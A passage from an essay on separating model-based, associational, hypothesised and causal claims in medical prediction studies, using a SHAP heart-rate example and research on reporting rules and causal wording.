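Lin and Liu adapt a rule from economics to address the causal step. Authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and list its assumptions. They would also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. In the earlier hospital example, they would write that the drug prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients *if severity is the only confounder*. The rule would expose an unsupported causal claim only if authors acknowledged that the claim was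 causal. Lin and Liu have not measured the rule's effect either.

Ramspek and colleagues found that only 1 of the 46 confused studies reported following a guideline, compared with 10 of the other 134. These numbers are too small to rule out either a large benefit from guidelines or some harm. The difference in expertise is clearer, with 22% of the confused studies having an author from an epidemiology department, compared with 43% of the others. Epidemiologists may well prevent such mistakes, but the studies they join may also differ in other ways, so this association doesn't show that adding an epidemiologist would fix a paper.

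Wang and colleagues tested a practical check, but only in simulations. They trained many models that predicted about equally well and compared their explanations. Where the explanations agreed, they were more likely to match the true relationships, especially the true ranking of features. This check can reveal unstable explanations, but it can't detect a suppressor that every good model uses, such as breakfast in the blood test. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

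### One sentence, four claims

Luo and colleagues' statement that a heart rate above 90 "elevated the risk of poor outcome" is typical of how researchers describe SHAP results. It could mean four different things:

| Claim | Wording | Check |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | Heart rates above 90 raised the model's predicted risk. | Enter different heart rates, keep the other inputs fixed, and repeat with retrained models. |
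| Association | Patients with heart rates above 90 had poor outcomes more often. | Compare the share of poor outcomes above and below 90, with a measure of uncertainty, and repeat in another hospital. |
| Domain hypothesis | A fast heart rate may be a sign of the body's stress response to severe bleeding. | Measure stress hormones and test rival explanations, such as fever. |
| Causal claim about the world | Slowing the heart would make a poor outcome less likely. | Randomly assign a drug that slows the heart, or adjust for confounders in an observational study designed for this question. |

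Luo and colleagues' SHAP plots support the claim about the model. Entering new heart rates into the model would test that claim more directly, because a SHAP value averages over many comparisons.

The evidence for an association is weaker. Patients with poor outcomes had an average heart rate of 85 beats per minute, compared with 80 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.5 to 10.5. The association may be real, but these averages don't establish it. They also don't compare patients above and below 90, which is what the sentence is about.

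The stress hypothesis is only an illustration, and a neurologist might suggest a better one. It predicts that heart rate would do little to predict the outcome among patients with similar levels of stress hormones. If fever explained the pattern instead, the same should be true among patients with the same temperature. Even if the stress hypothesis were right, it would give no reason to expect slowing the heart to help, because the bleeding would still cause damage.

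A trial would answer a slightly different question from the one in the table, because doctors can't change a patient's heart rate alone. They would have to give a drug that probably also lowers blood pressure, so the trial would measure the effect of the drug.

A version that fits the evidence could read: "Heart rates above 90 raised the model's predicted risk. Average heart rate did not differ clearly between patients with good and poor outcomes. We did not test whether slowing the heart improves recovery." A doctor who reads this knows that the study gives no reason to prescribe anything.

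### When careful wording hides the aim

One objection is that strict wording can make papers less honest. Researchers often study a risk factor because they hope someone can change it. If they have to write "associated with" throughout, that hope still shapes which variables they study and what they recommend, but readers can no longer see it. Authors can also deflect criticism of their causal reasoning by saying they never claimed a cause.

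Haber and colleagues support this objection, concluding that avoiding causal words adds little clarity. They want authors to state openly when their question is causal. The journal *JAMA* reserves causal language for randomised trials, and its articles had the weakest causal wording of the 18 journals. But this doesn't show that *JAMA*'s readers drew fewer causal conclusions, because many of them may take "associate" to imply causation anyway.

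The objection holds for rules that only replace words, but splitting a sentence into separate claims keeps the causal claim and makes authors state their evidence for it. Researchers who hope to treat a fast heart rate can say so in the introduction: "We want to know whether slowing the heart improves recovery." They then need a causal graph, a reason for each variable they adjust for, and an analysis designed for that question. If they have only a prediction model and a SHAP chart, they can still publish the question as a reason for someone to run the trial.
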